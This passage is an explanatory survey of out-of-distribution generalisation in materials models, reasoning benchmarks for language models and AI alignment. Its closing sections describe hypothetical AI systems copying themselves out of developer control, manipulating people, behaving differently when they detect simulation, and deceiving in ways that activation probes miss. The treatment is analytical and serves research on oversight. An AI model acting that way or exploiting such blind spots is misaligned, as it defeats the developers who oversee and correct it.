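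The symmetry tests were easy because materials with different symmetry can have nearly the same structure. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly along one axis makes it tetragonal, so the training set still contains structures similar to the cubic crystals after every cubic one is removed. Li and colleagues also tried removing all materials that resembled a given structural prototype. The graph network still scored above 0.95 on every family except the Heusler-like structures, where it scored 0.86.

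### Why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen failed

The amount of training data did not explain the poor results for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, since its rank correlation with the scores was only −0.2. Electronegativity did not explain them either, because the graph network scored above 0.96 on sulphur, chlorine and bromine, which are also electronegative. Scores on familiar materials did not predict how well a model would do on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The random forest had the lowest random-split score of the five models but was the best or second best on all three elements.

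The graph network predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true energies, at about 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. The best straight-line correction raises R² to the square of the correlation, about 0.49 for hydrogen and 0.81 for oxygen. A model with an R² near zero can therefore still rank oxygen compounds well, and a few labelled compounds might be enough to correct most of its error.

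To find the source of the errors, Li and colleagues trained boosted trees on data that left out one element's compounds, then used them to predict the whole dataset. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors and used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, to see which features the second model relied on. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, composition mattered much more than structure. For chlorine, which the first model had predicted well, composition contributed much less. They concluded from this that chemistry relates to energy differently for the first three elements.

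The second model resembles a comparison model because it uses labels from the new setting. But it learned its corrections from the same compounds the researchers then analysed, so its results don't show how well it would predict other compounds. To test this directly, the researchers could train the model on half of the hydrogen compounds and predict the other half.

The random split gives indirect evidence, because it puts compounds of every element in both the training and test sets. The boosted trees' score of 0.979 suggests that their descriptors are adequate once training includes examples of each element, although an overall score can hide a weak result for one element. Li and colleagues suspect that the descriptors fail to capture something essential about certain nonmetals. Both can be true, because the descriptors may distinguish hydrogen compounds well enough for a model to learn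 their energies from examples, but not relate hydrogen to other elements well enough for it to predict those energies without examples.

### Coverage and the effect of more data

Li and colleagues separate two meanings of "out-of-distribution". A test set is *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set, and *representationally* out-of-distribution if it lies outside the region of feature space covered by the training data. They counted a test material as covered if the density of training materials around it, in a two-dimensional projection of that space, was above a fixed threshold.

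| Materials left out of training | Share covered |
|---|---|
| any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| five or more different elements | 92% |
| magnesium | 76% |
| oxygen | 13% |
| hydrogen | 13% |

Almost all the materials with five or more elements were in covered regions, and the graph network's error on them was lower than on its random test set, although earlier work had presented success on such materials as an ability that emerges in large models. Hydrogen was one of the two elements with the worst results overall, but the hydrogen compounds in covered regions had an R² of 0.8.

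The error on materials of five or more elements fell steadily with more training data. When fluorine was left out of the training data, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 structures made the predictions for fluorine compounds worse. Longer training had a similar effect. The boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then rose, while their error on familiar materials kept falling.

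On the largest database, the graph network's errors on hydrogen compounds were centred on zero when it trained on 1% of the structures without hydrogen. When it trained on more of them, the errors shifted upwards and spread out, because the extra structures strengthened a rule that suited other elements. An engineer can test for this by plotting the error on a held-out group against the amount of training data. If that error stays flat or rises while the error on familiar cases falls, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help.

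### Why on-off features prevent transfer

*One-hot encoding* gives each element its own on-off feature. Suppose a model uses this encoding and adds up a weight for every element present. If the training data contains no magnesium, the model multiplies the magnesium weight by 0 in every training case, so any value of that weight fits the data equally well. The prediction for a magnesium compound then depends on the weight's starting value, or on a rule that sets unused weights to zero.

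When a model's features are properties that elements share, such as electronegativity, even a small dataset can be enough for it to predict well on an element left out of training. Li and colleagues selected about 1,200 structures made only of the six metals from chromium to copper, and trained boosted trees with one metal left out at a time. The trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on structures containing the left-out metal, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

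The language model receives each element as a text symbol, which Li and colleagues compare to one-hot encoding. It did slightly better than the boosted trees on the random split but was the worst model on most of the tasks that left out an element. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the symbols don't show which elements are similar. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024) report in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* that replacing one-hot encoding with physical properties significantly improved predictions for unfamiliar materials, especially when the training set was small.

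### Validation just past the training window

In *near-boundary validation*, the engineer fits each candidate rule to data inside the training window, then picks the one with the lowest error on data just outside it. Rules that agree inside the window may already differ there.

Aguilar and colleagues compared near-boundary validation with cross-validation in 300 sine-fitting trials. Each method chose among four models fitted to 200 points between −π and 0: a weighted sum of sine and cosine, a seventh-degree polynomial, a ninth-degree polynomial and a straight line. Cross-validation correctly chose the sum of sine and cosine in 81.3% of the trials, while near-boundary validation, using 100 points between 0 and π, chose it in all of them. The gap stayed about as large when the researchers varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

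The method got its perfect score with a strip as wide as the training window. With a strip of 0.02, or 0.6% of the training window, it was right in only 57% to 69% of trials. At 0.04 it was right in at most 72%, still worse than cross-validation. The candidates diverge little across a narrow strip, so noise can hide the difference between them.

In the braking example, a power law and an exponential both fit the two dry measurements. At 22 m/s the power law predicts 35.2 m and the exponential 38.4 m. If a test stop has a standard error of 50 cm, one stop at that speed identifies the right rule 99.9% of the time. At 20.1 m/s the predictions differ by only 11 cm, so one stop identifies the right rule 55% of the time, and it would take about 770 stops to be as reliable as one stop at 22 m/s.

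Near-boundary validation can't help if nobody can collect data beyond the window. It also picks the best of the candidates, even if all of them are wrong. It can't distinguish rules whose predictions differ only beyond the validation strip. For example, if hot rubber starts to lose grip at 30 m/s, a strip that ends at 25 m/s contains no evidence of it.

### The error of a sparse fit

Aguilar and colleagues also propose a quicker check for cases with many candidate feature maps. For each candidate, a method called SINDy fits an equation with only a few terms to the training data. The error of that equation in the new region is the *sparse-fit residual*, and a value near zero suggests that the features suit the underlying law.

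The planet data show why the check uses the new region. The table gives scaled squared errors for equations fitted to planets close to their stars and then applied to planets far from theirs.

| Features | Near planets | Far planets |
|---|---|---|
| logarithms of distance and star's mass | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
| logarithm of distance, star's mass | 0.0008 | 2.74 |
| logarithms of distance and star's temperature | 0.0011 | 0.037 |
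| logarithms of distance and star's radius | 0.0012 | 0.153 |

The first two feature maps fit the near planets almost equally well, but the second's error on the far planets is more than 200 times the first's. Another test covered 35 pairings of simple functions with feature maps, each labelled correct or wrong in advance. The residual was below 0.00005 for every pairing labelled correct and above 0.09 for every pairing labelled wrong.

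This check takes less compute than training a full model for each candidate. But it needs answers from the new region, or rates of change there, so it can't predict success before anyone has labelled cases. It also requires the law to have a short polynomial form in one of the candidate features. For tanh(5 sin x · cos 2x), every candidate left a residual of at least 0.19. The researchers take this to mean that no candidate allows an exact fit, and they don't use these residuals to rank the candidates.

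A high residual can also come from the fitting method. SINDy could have built the rate of change of sin 2x, which is 2cos²x − 2sin²x, from sin x and cos x, but it returned a six-term equation with a residual of 0.096. The researchers had labelled that pairing wrong. A low residual doesn't show that every feature is necessary. Adding the star's radius and temperature to the correct planet features lowered the residual from 0.012 to 0.0105, although Kepler's law uses neither.

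### Scores that estimate competence without labels

When there are no labels from the new setting, a *competence score* can estimate which individual predictions to trust. One simple version measures the distance from a new case x to the nearest training case in the model's feature space:

s(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖.

A larger distance should mean a less reliable prediction, so the user accepts only cases below a threshold.

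*Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) tested nine such scores with nine image classifiers on 32 tasks. In each task, a classifier was trained on all but one of a dataset's domains (for example, photographs, paintings and sketches) and then classified images from the remaining one (for example, cartoons). The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table gives median results for a nearest-neighbour score, with accuracy differences in percentage points.

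| Dataset | Gain over accepting every new image | Difference from accuracy on familiar images | Share of new images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +11 | 0 | 66% |
| OfficeHome | +8 | −13 | 82% |
| VLCS | +2 | −9 | 87% |
| TerraIncognita | +32 | −8 | 37% |
| DomainNet | +4 | −6 | 85% |
| SVIRO | +4 | 0 | 28% |

Accuracy generally fell as the distance grew, so the score is useful for ranking cases. But on four of the six datasets, accuracy on the accepted images was still lower than on familiar ones. The results also varied widely. On TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the gain ranged from 12 to 51 points across classifiers and locations.

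The classifier's confidence was a poor substitute on that dataset. Rejecting images with a low top probability raised accuracy by only 4 points. This rule accepted 85% of the images, and accuracy on those was 38 points below accuracy on familiar images. Scores based on features were also better than confidence at rejecting objects from classes absent from training. On the other datasets, with only known classes, the two kinds of score usually performed about equally well.

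Müller and colleagues then tried to choose a threshold that would guarantee the same accuracy on accepted new images as on familiar ones. They used familiar images to learn how the chance of error depends on the score, and accepted a new image only if its estimated chance of error was low enough. This usually worked with the best feature-based score, but few images were accepted. Using a score based on the classifier's outputs let more images through, but accuracy often fell below the target. The method assumes that a given score means the same chance of error in both settings, which can be false in a new domain. Classifiers trained with methods meant for new domains were no more accurate on accepted images than an ordinary classifier.

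### Can a learned distance detect what the features discard?

All nine scores use the classifier's last hidden layer or its outputs, so they can be criticised as circular, because training may have removed the factor that makes a new case different. Suppose a network's features omit tread. A car with worn tyres and one with good tyres then have the same features, φ(a) = φ(b), and therefore the same prediction and the same score, s(a) = s(b). The car with worn tyres may be at distance zero from a training case even though the prediction for it is 30.6 m too short.

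The objection is correct for factors that the network discards, and it applies to every score computed from the features alone. The scores can still be useful for factors that the features retain. If the network encodes speed, for example, an unfamiliar speed can produce a large distance. A large distance doesn't by definition mean a large error, but labelled cases can show whether the two go together. When Li and colleagues left oxygen out of the training data, most oxygen compounds were far from that data in the graph network's feature space, and the calculated energies showed that the network's predictions for them were poor.

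An engineer can look for discarded factors by measuring distance in features that the model didn't learn, such as the hand-designed descriptors in the materials study, which don't depend on what the model is trained to predict. If a new case is far from the training data in those descriptors but close in the network's own features, the network's features give little weight to some difference between them. Labelled cases can show whether that difference affects what the model is meant to predict.

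If measurements of the factor are available, the engineer can also train a small model to predict it, in this case tread depth, from the network's last hidden layer. Success means that the layer still contains the information, though the network may not use it. Failure suggests that the layer has lost the information or that the small model is too simple to extract it.

Neither test works if the raw data also lacks tread, because every distance computed from the record then omits it. The engineer has to suspect from knowledge of tyres that tread is the missing feature, or find large errors among labelled stops by cars that happen to have worn tyres.

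## Applying the three questions to language models

An engineer testing the braking model starts by listing the factors and tabulating their values in the training data. A large language model is a network that learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of it. Most developers don't publish that collection, so researchers usually can't make the same table. As Zhang, Neubig and Yue note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers therefore can't establish which reasoning steps a model had learned before an experiment began.

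Suppose a language model gives the right braking distance for a wet road at 20 m/s. It may have combined what it learned about wet roads and about speed, or its training text may have included a table of stopping distances that lists this case. The range of speeds in the training text is also uncertain, so 40 m/s may not be an extrapolation.

Counting can sometimes show that new combinations must exist. If texts draw on 10,000 different skills, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five. A collection of 100 billion passages, each using one such set, would cover at most one set in eight million. But people write problems that combine common skills, so this argument doesn't show that any particular test question is new.

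### Substitutes for the missing table

One substitute is to train a small model from scratch on artificial data. Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems from graphs of quantities that depend on one another. They could set the number of operations in a problem separately from its story, which might be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Their models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. The researchers knew exactly what was new to the models, but models trained this way lack the background knowledge of commercial ones.

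A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can search it for a test question. A match shows that the question isn't new. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and puzzles with the names changed. The reasoning a question needs may also appear in text that shares no words with it. A search has to cover the text from every stage of training, and its result applies only to models trained on that text.

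The remaining substitute is to write new tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols, and the factory can remove a symbol from the front of the tape or add one to the end. They invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new families of puzzles. They argue that no model can have seen the language, the puzzles or the strategies they require.

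The claim is convincing for the language and the puzzles but less so for the strategies. The researchers compare the game's logic to finite-state automata, simple machines that many computer science textbooks explain, so a model that has learned about them could be recombining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar notation.

Testing models on new tasks also doesn't control for other differences between test runs. *A2RBench* (2026) generates abstract reasoning problems automatically. On 108 of them, GPT-5 scored 38%, while the later models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 18% and 23%. GPT-5 used about three times as many tokens per problem as either later model, so its higher score may reflect longer reasoning rather than better generalisation.

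### New combinations of practised steps

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, the study behind the earlier example of the bolt, bracket and hinge, tested recombination directly. The study used 24 functions that transform a string of characters and 10 routing rules that determine which earlier results go into a later step. For example, a problem might apply one function to the outputs of two others.

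Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tried problems itself and received a reward when the final answer was correct. In one experiment, the model trained on chains of two or three functions and was tested on both familiar chains and new ones.

| Training | Familiar, two steps | New, two steps | Familiar, three steps | New, three steps |
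|---|---|---|---|---|
| worked solutions only | 91% | 30% | 83% | 22% |
| worked solutions, then RL | 99% | 67% | 98% | 55% |

Every function and both chain lengths occurred in training, so only the combinations were new. Imitation produced high scores on familiar chains but low scores on new ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) more than doubled the scores on new chains. When the worked solutions left out four functions that RL still included, the final score on new three-step chains fell from 55% to 36%, while the score on familiar ones fell only from 98% to 96%.

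In another experiment, the only chains used in training had three steps, and the test chains had four. Imitation alone scored 4.8%. Adding RL on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and adding RL on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%. Practice in combining functions helped much more than practice in using them individually. But the tests changed both the length and the combination of functions, so either could have caused the remaining errors.

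Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested combinations of mathematical skills with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. For example, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

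The answer is x² + 1. After RL, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but its scores on combined problems typically rose by about 6 percentage points or less, and for this pair of skills they didn't rise at all.

The same group's later benchmark, DELTA, gave a better result. In it, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Training covered rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity and several other conditions one at a time. On new pairs, such as a moving box with gravity, the success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that a program can merge the code for two conditions, while the mathematical problems require a new line of reasoning.

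This explanation fits the theorem about known rules of combination, because code for gravity and code for a moving box can often go side by side in the same program. No similarly simple rule lets a learner infer that a method for integers also works for polynomials. The comparison is not controlled, though, since the two studies used different models and amounts of training.

Zhang and colleagues tested how rare an ingredient can be in the original training data before RL fails to build on it. They trained models on problems set in one kind of story, with 2 to 20 operations, and in a second kind, with only two. They then used RL on both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, RL failed to teach it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of the second kind.

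RL had already included long problems of the second kind, so this did not test unseen combinations. It shows that a model must get some answers right before it can learn by trial and error from a reward for correct answers. A little prior exposure made that possible.

### Longer problems

Length is a factor with a range, so solving a problem longer than any in training requires extrapolation. OMEGA tests this by training on the two easiest levels of each type of problem and testing on the third. On logic puzzles, the model started at about 30%, and RL added 61 points at the training levels and 53 at the harder one. On geometry, RL added 31 points at the training levels but only 8 at the harder one. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%.

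The accuracy of four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, also fell to near zero on OMEGA's hardest levels. Small errors could explain part of this decline. If each step is correct 99% of the time, a chain of 100 independent steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. But the researchers found another cause in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers about the rank of a matrix. Calculations took up about 65% of its reasoning on the easiest problems and under 40% on the hardest, where guesses took up more of the rest. Its calculations were more accurate on the harder problems.

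Zhang and colleagues tested generalisation to longer problems in models whose training data was known. The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers measured pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is fully correct. This measure detects rare successes, since a model that is right on 1% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which neither stage of training had included. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL on any range left pass@128 unchanged but made the first attempt more reliable. The researchers recommend training on problems the model occasionally solves.

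Writing out the reasoning can make extrapolation harder. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026, *Boule or Baguette?*) fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. One version wrote a proof before answering, and another answered immediately. Both were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

Writing proofs generally helped on varied statements with fairly short proofs, especially in larger models. On a narrow set of statements about fitting pigeons into holes, whose proofs can be exponentially long, the version that answered immediately did better by up to 50 points. The test required a different extrapolation from each version, because the proof-writing model had to produce a longer text than any it had produced in training, while the other still produced one word. Tong and colleagues found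 that failure to finish became a serious problem for the proof-writing models, even though they made fewer ordinary mistakes.

These models learned to imitate proofs from a fixed search procedure, so the result may not hold for models that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning. The result also concerns only the final answer, and a correct answer did not always come with a valid proof.

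Training a model on only the final answers can fail too. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), one type of model trained this way performed at or close to chance on sequences twice the maximum training length, for every modulus the researchers tried from 2 to 100.

Another approach is to split a long task into several short ones. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trains a harness, the software that manages a model's inputs and calls, to pass parts of a task to other copies of the model. If each part has a familiar length, only the method of combining the parts has to generalise to longer tasks. The evaluation uses texts 2 to 64 times as long as those in training. In one task the number of items to find also rises from two to eight, so we couldn't tell whether a failure there came from the longer text or the extra items.

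### New strategies

OMEGA's third test requires a method that the RL problems did not cover. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three copies of c, two of a and two of t. Adding the counts for words with three, two and one c gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Here it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

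The problem contains all the information needed, so the features are sufficient, but finding the method is difficult. After RL, scores on such problems were often 0%. The largest gain was 10 points, and the researchers found that this gain came from the old method, which still worked on some simple cases. In DELTA, scores also stayed near zero on simulations with special starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly.

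A strategy that is missing from the RL problems may still be familiar from pretraining. On matrix rank problems that required the supposedly new strategy, the model scored 70% before RL and 30 points lower afterwards. It had probably learned a suitable method before RL, and practising a different one made it less likely to use the first.

Manufactoria puzzles provide the best evidence that RL can teach a model to do something it could not do before. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Training first rewarded it for the share of test cases that its factory handled correctly, then only for handling all of them. For about 450 steps of the second stage, it solved under 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose suddenly, eventually reaching 100% on held-out puzzles. Those puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, so the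 model did not have to transfer its new skill to a different kind of problem. The same approach failed on a harder family.

These scores come from small models or leading models from 2025, so they don't show what the best current models can do. By July 2026, OpenAI had credited its GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. If that is right, low scores on OMEGA are poor evidence that language models in general can't find new strategies. But because the model's training data is undisclosed, the proof doesn't show whether the strategy was new or combined known methods. The separate training and test sets in OMEGA and DELTA can still help answer that question for newer models.

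### What an ARC-AGI score leaves open

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks whose puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar to every solver. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each task in the second version, so the tasks contain enough information for a solver with human background knowledge, though not necessarily for every learner. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently a system learns to play two-dimensional games that are new to it.

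ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with different software around it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

| Test condition | What carries over between steps | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
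| Standard harness | notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness | the model's reasoning, with long histories shortened | 99.9% |

The descriptions of the two harnesses come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. OpenAI found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action.

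The third question, whether the features determine the answer, helps explain these differences. Suppose a model playing a game has pressed a switch whose effect isn't visible on the current screen. If discarding its reasoning leaves the model with no record of the press, two situations that require different moves look identical to it. This is a feature collision, and a low score may come from the lost information instead of a failure to generalise.

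OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replies that a fair comparison between models needs the same setup for all of them. Both are right, because the first approach estimates what a complete system can achieve and the second compares models under fixed conditions. Companies' self-reported scores are harder to compare because, as ARC Prize warns, they often use different data and prompts.

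Neither of Astra's scores shows which kind of generalisation took place. The model may have combined familiar rules, such as collecting a key to open a door. It may have applied a known approach to a longer game, or worked out a rule unlike any in its training data. That data may also have included games similar to those in the test. ARC Prize doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic.

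Replays of the games provide more evidence than scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and the models' written reasoning, although both models scored under 0.5%. A stronger test would be to list the rules each game uses, then compare the models' results on games that recombine rules from public examples with their results on games that introduce new rules. The results would still depend on what else the models had trained on.

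### Forks and the shape of the training data

In *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026), Herd applies a similar analysis to AI alignment, meaning whether AI systems' goals and conduct are what people intended. He argues that "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are too coarse, because a case's distance and direction from the training data both matter. He pictures the training data as an island and uses a network that recognises forks as his example.

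| Place on the map | Test case | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| on the island | a familiar fork from a held-out angle | from the same distribution |
| near the shore | a new fork of a similar design | slightly different |
| in a lake | a fork with four tines, after training on three and five | a gap within the range |
| in a bay | a fork with two or six tines, after training on three to five | outside the range on one dimension |
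| out at sea | a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against a light | outside on several dimensions |

The map has no separate place for new combinations, such as a wooden fork with four tines when training included wooden forks and four-tined metal forks but no four-tined wooden ones. It also has no place for missing features. A photograph of only the handle doesn't show how many tines a fork has, however many forks the network has seen.

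People may also disagree about whether the fork with six tines is a fork. As with Armstrong's temperature example, someone has to decide what the concept should cover before anyone can mark a test answer wrong. In Herd's alignment example, a well-behaved AI system notices that humans are only a small part of all the beings it could help or harm.

He considers the step from training a chatbot to letting it run the world a large extrapolation. He proposes training on a wider range of decisions, including rare and serious ones. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the system should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the system realises that it could influence people so that the world runs in ways most of them would prefer. Training should also vary details that ought to make no difference, such as the setting or the length of the conversation,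 just as earlier researchers varied wall colours and lighting in simulations to prepare robots for real rooms.

Herd expects this to help but not to solve alignment on its own, and says that little research has tested it directly. It could backfire if most of a system's training rewards seeking power and a final stage teaches it to call itself a helpful assistant. A system that reasons well might notice the conflict and conclude that it had been wrong about its own goals.

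### From small tasks to high-stakes decisions

A good record on ordinary tasks is strong evidence about more tasks of the same kind. If a system handles a million independent tasks without one serious violation, the rate of violations on such tasks is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But suppose only one task in ten million gives the system a chance to take control of something important. The million tasks then have a 90% chance of including no such case, and the record is compatible with any rate of violations in those cases.

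The best argument for trusting the record is that conduct depends on concepts that large and small decisions share. A system that represents deception in the same way whether it involves a user's calendar entry or a government could carry its refusal over from one case to the other, much as a model that described elements by shared properties could make predictions about a missing metal. Pretraining probably helps, since books and news reports contain many accounts of coups, betrayals and abuses of power. Herd also finds it arguably remarkable how well Claude, Anthropic's language model, carries over ethical judgements from chat and simple agent tasks.

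The best argument against expecting a language model's obedience in small tasks to carry over to high-stakes ones is that several rules produce the same conduct in small tasks. A system may follow instructions because it accepts human control, because approval was rewarded, or because it had nothing to gain by disobeying. These rules lead to different conduct only when disobedience would succeed and bring a large gain. If that opportunity never varied in training, the data can't determine which rule the system learned, and more small tasks of the same kind would not help. Images of red circles and blue squares likewise can't determine what to do with a red square.

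Good conduct in small tasks is therefore not enough to justify expecting good conduct in high-stakes decisions. We also need reasons to think that the stakes don't change how the system decides, and broader training can supply some of them. If training includes some high-stakes decisions, and includes a particular kind of request only with low stakes, then that kind of request with high stakes is a new combination instead of an extrapolation.

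Training can still hardly vary whether a high-stakes decision is real, because its high-stakes decisions are simulated. A system that can tell simulations from reality may follow one rule in simulations and another outside them. The simulated cases are much better evidence if the system can't tell the difference, so whether broader training justifies confidence depends largely on whether it can. Near-boundary validation can help only up to the most serious real decisions that developers are willing to let the system make.

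Other failures would come from missing information. Two people may send exactly the same request for a chemical procedure, one for a safety course and the other to hurt someone. A system that sees only the request can't give each person the appropriate answer, whatever its values. It would need more information about the user, or a single policy that is acceptable for both.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

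Developers may want to check a system's honesty without relying on what it writes. A *probe* is a small model that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is false, from the language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe calculates

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. It might classify a statement as true if s is above zero and false otherwise.

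Suppose a probe works on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" but fails on negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". The failure could have at least three explanations. Let u be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let v be 1 when the place names match, as Paris and France do, and −1 when they don't.

If the activations contain both u and v, the problem is the training data. u and v always agree on simple statements, so a probe trained only on those may give them equal weight. On a negated statement they have opposite signs, so equal weights would make them cancel out. If the training data also included negated statements, the probe could learn that only u tracks truth.

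If the activations contain v and a separate signal for negation, but not u, a statement's truth depends on the combination of v and negation, as in exclusive-or. A linear probe can't represent this rule for both affirmative and negated statements, but a more flexible probe can. If the activations contain v but no signal for negation, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" produce a feature collision, and no probe on that layer can classify both correctly.

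As with the braking model, an engineer can tell these explanations apart by training comparison models on labelled examples of both kinds. Here the comparison models are linear and flexible probes. If both probes fail even with plenty of examples, another layer may still contain the signal.

A new range can cause a different kind of failure. Suppose that true statements score about 2 and false ones about −2 in short texts, but that every score rises by 3 in long conversations. The scores are then about 5 and 1, both above the probe's threshold, so it classifies every statement as true, although it still ranks the true ones higher. A few labelled examples from long conversations would be enough to correct the threshold. If the probe also ranked the statements wrongly, moving the threshold wouldn't fix that.

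Using a probe for false statements to detect deception also changes the target. A language model that repeats an error from its training text makes a false statement without deceiving anyone, and its activations may be the same as those for a true statement. A deceptive answer can also contain only true statements but leave out an important fact. The probe could miss both cases, even if it worked perfectly on the statements it was trained to classify.

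The training examples for a deception probe can also contain a proxy. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction to lie and no honest example does, the probe may detect the instruction. Engineers could test for this with honest answers to prompts that mention lying, and with deceptive answers given without an instruction to lie. The most important test would use deception that a system chose for its own reasons in a high-stakes setting. Without labelled examples of it, engineers can't train a comparison probe, so if the original probe detects no deception, they can't tell whether the system is honest, the probe transfers badly or the activations lack the signal.
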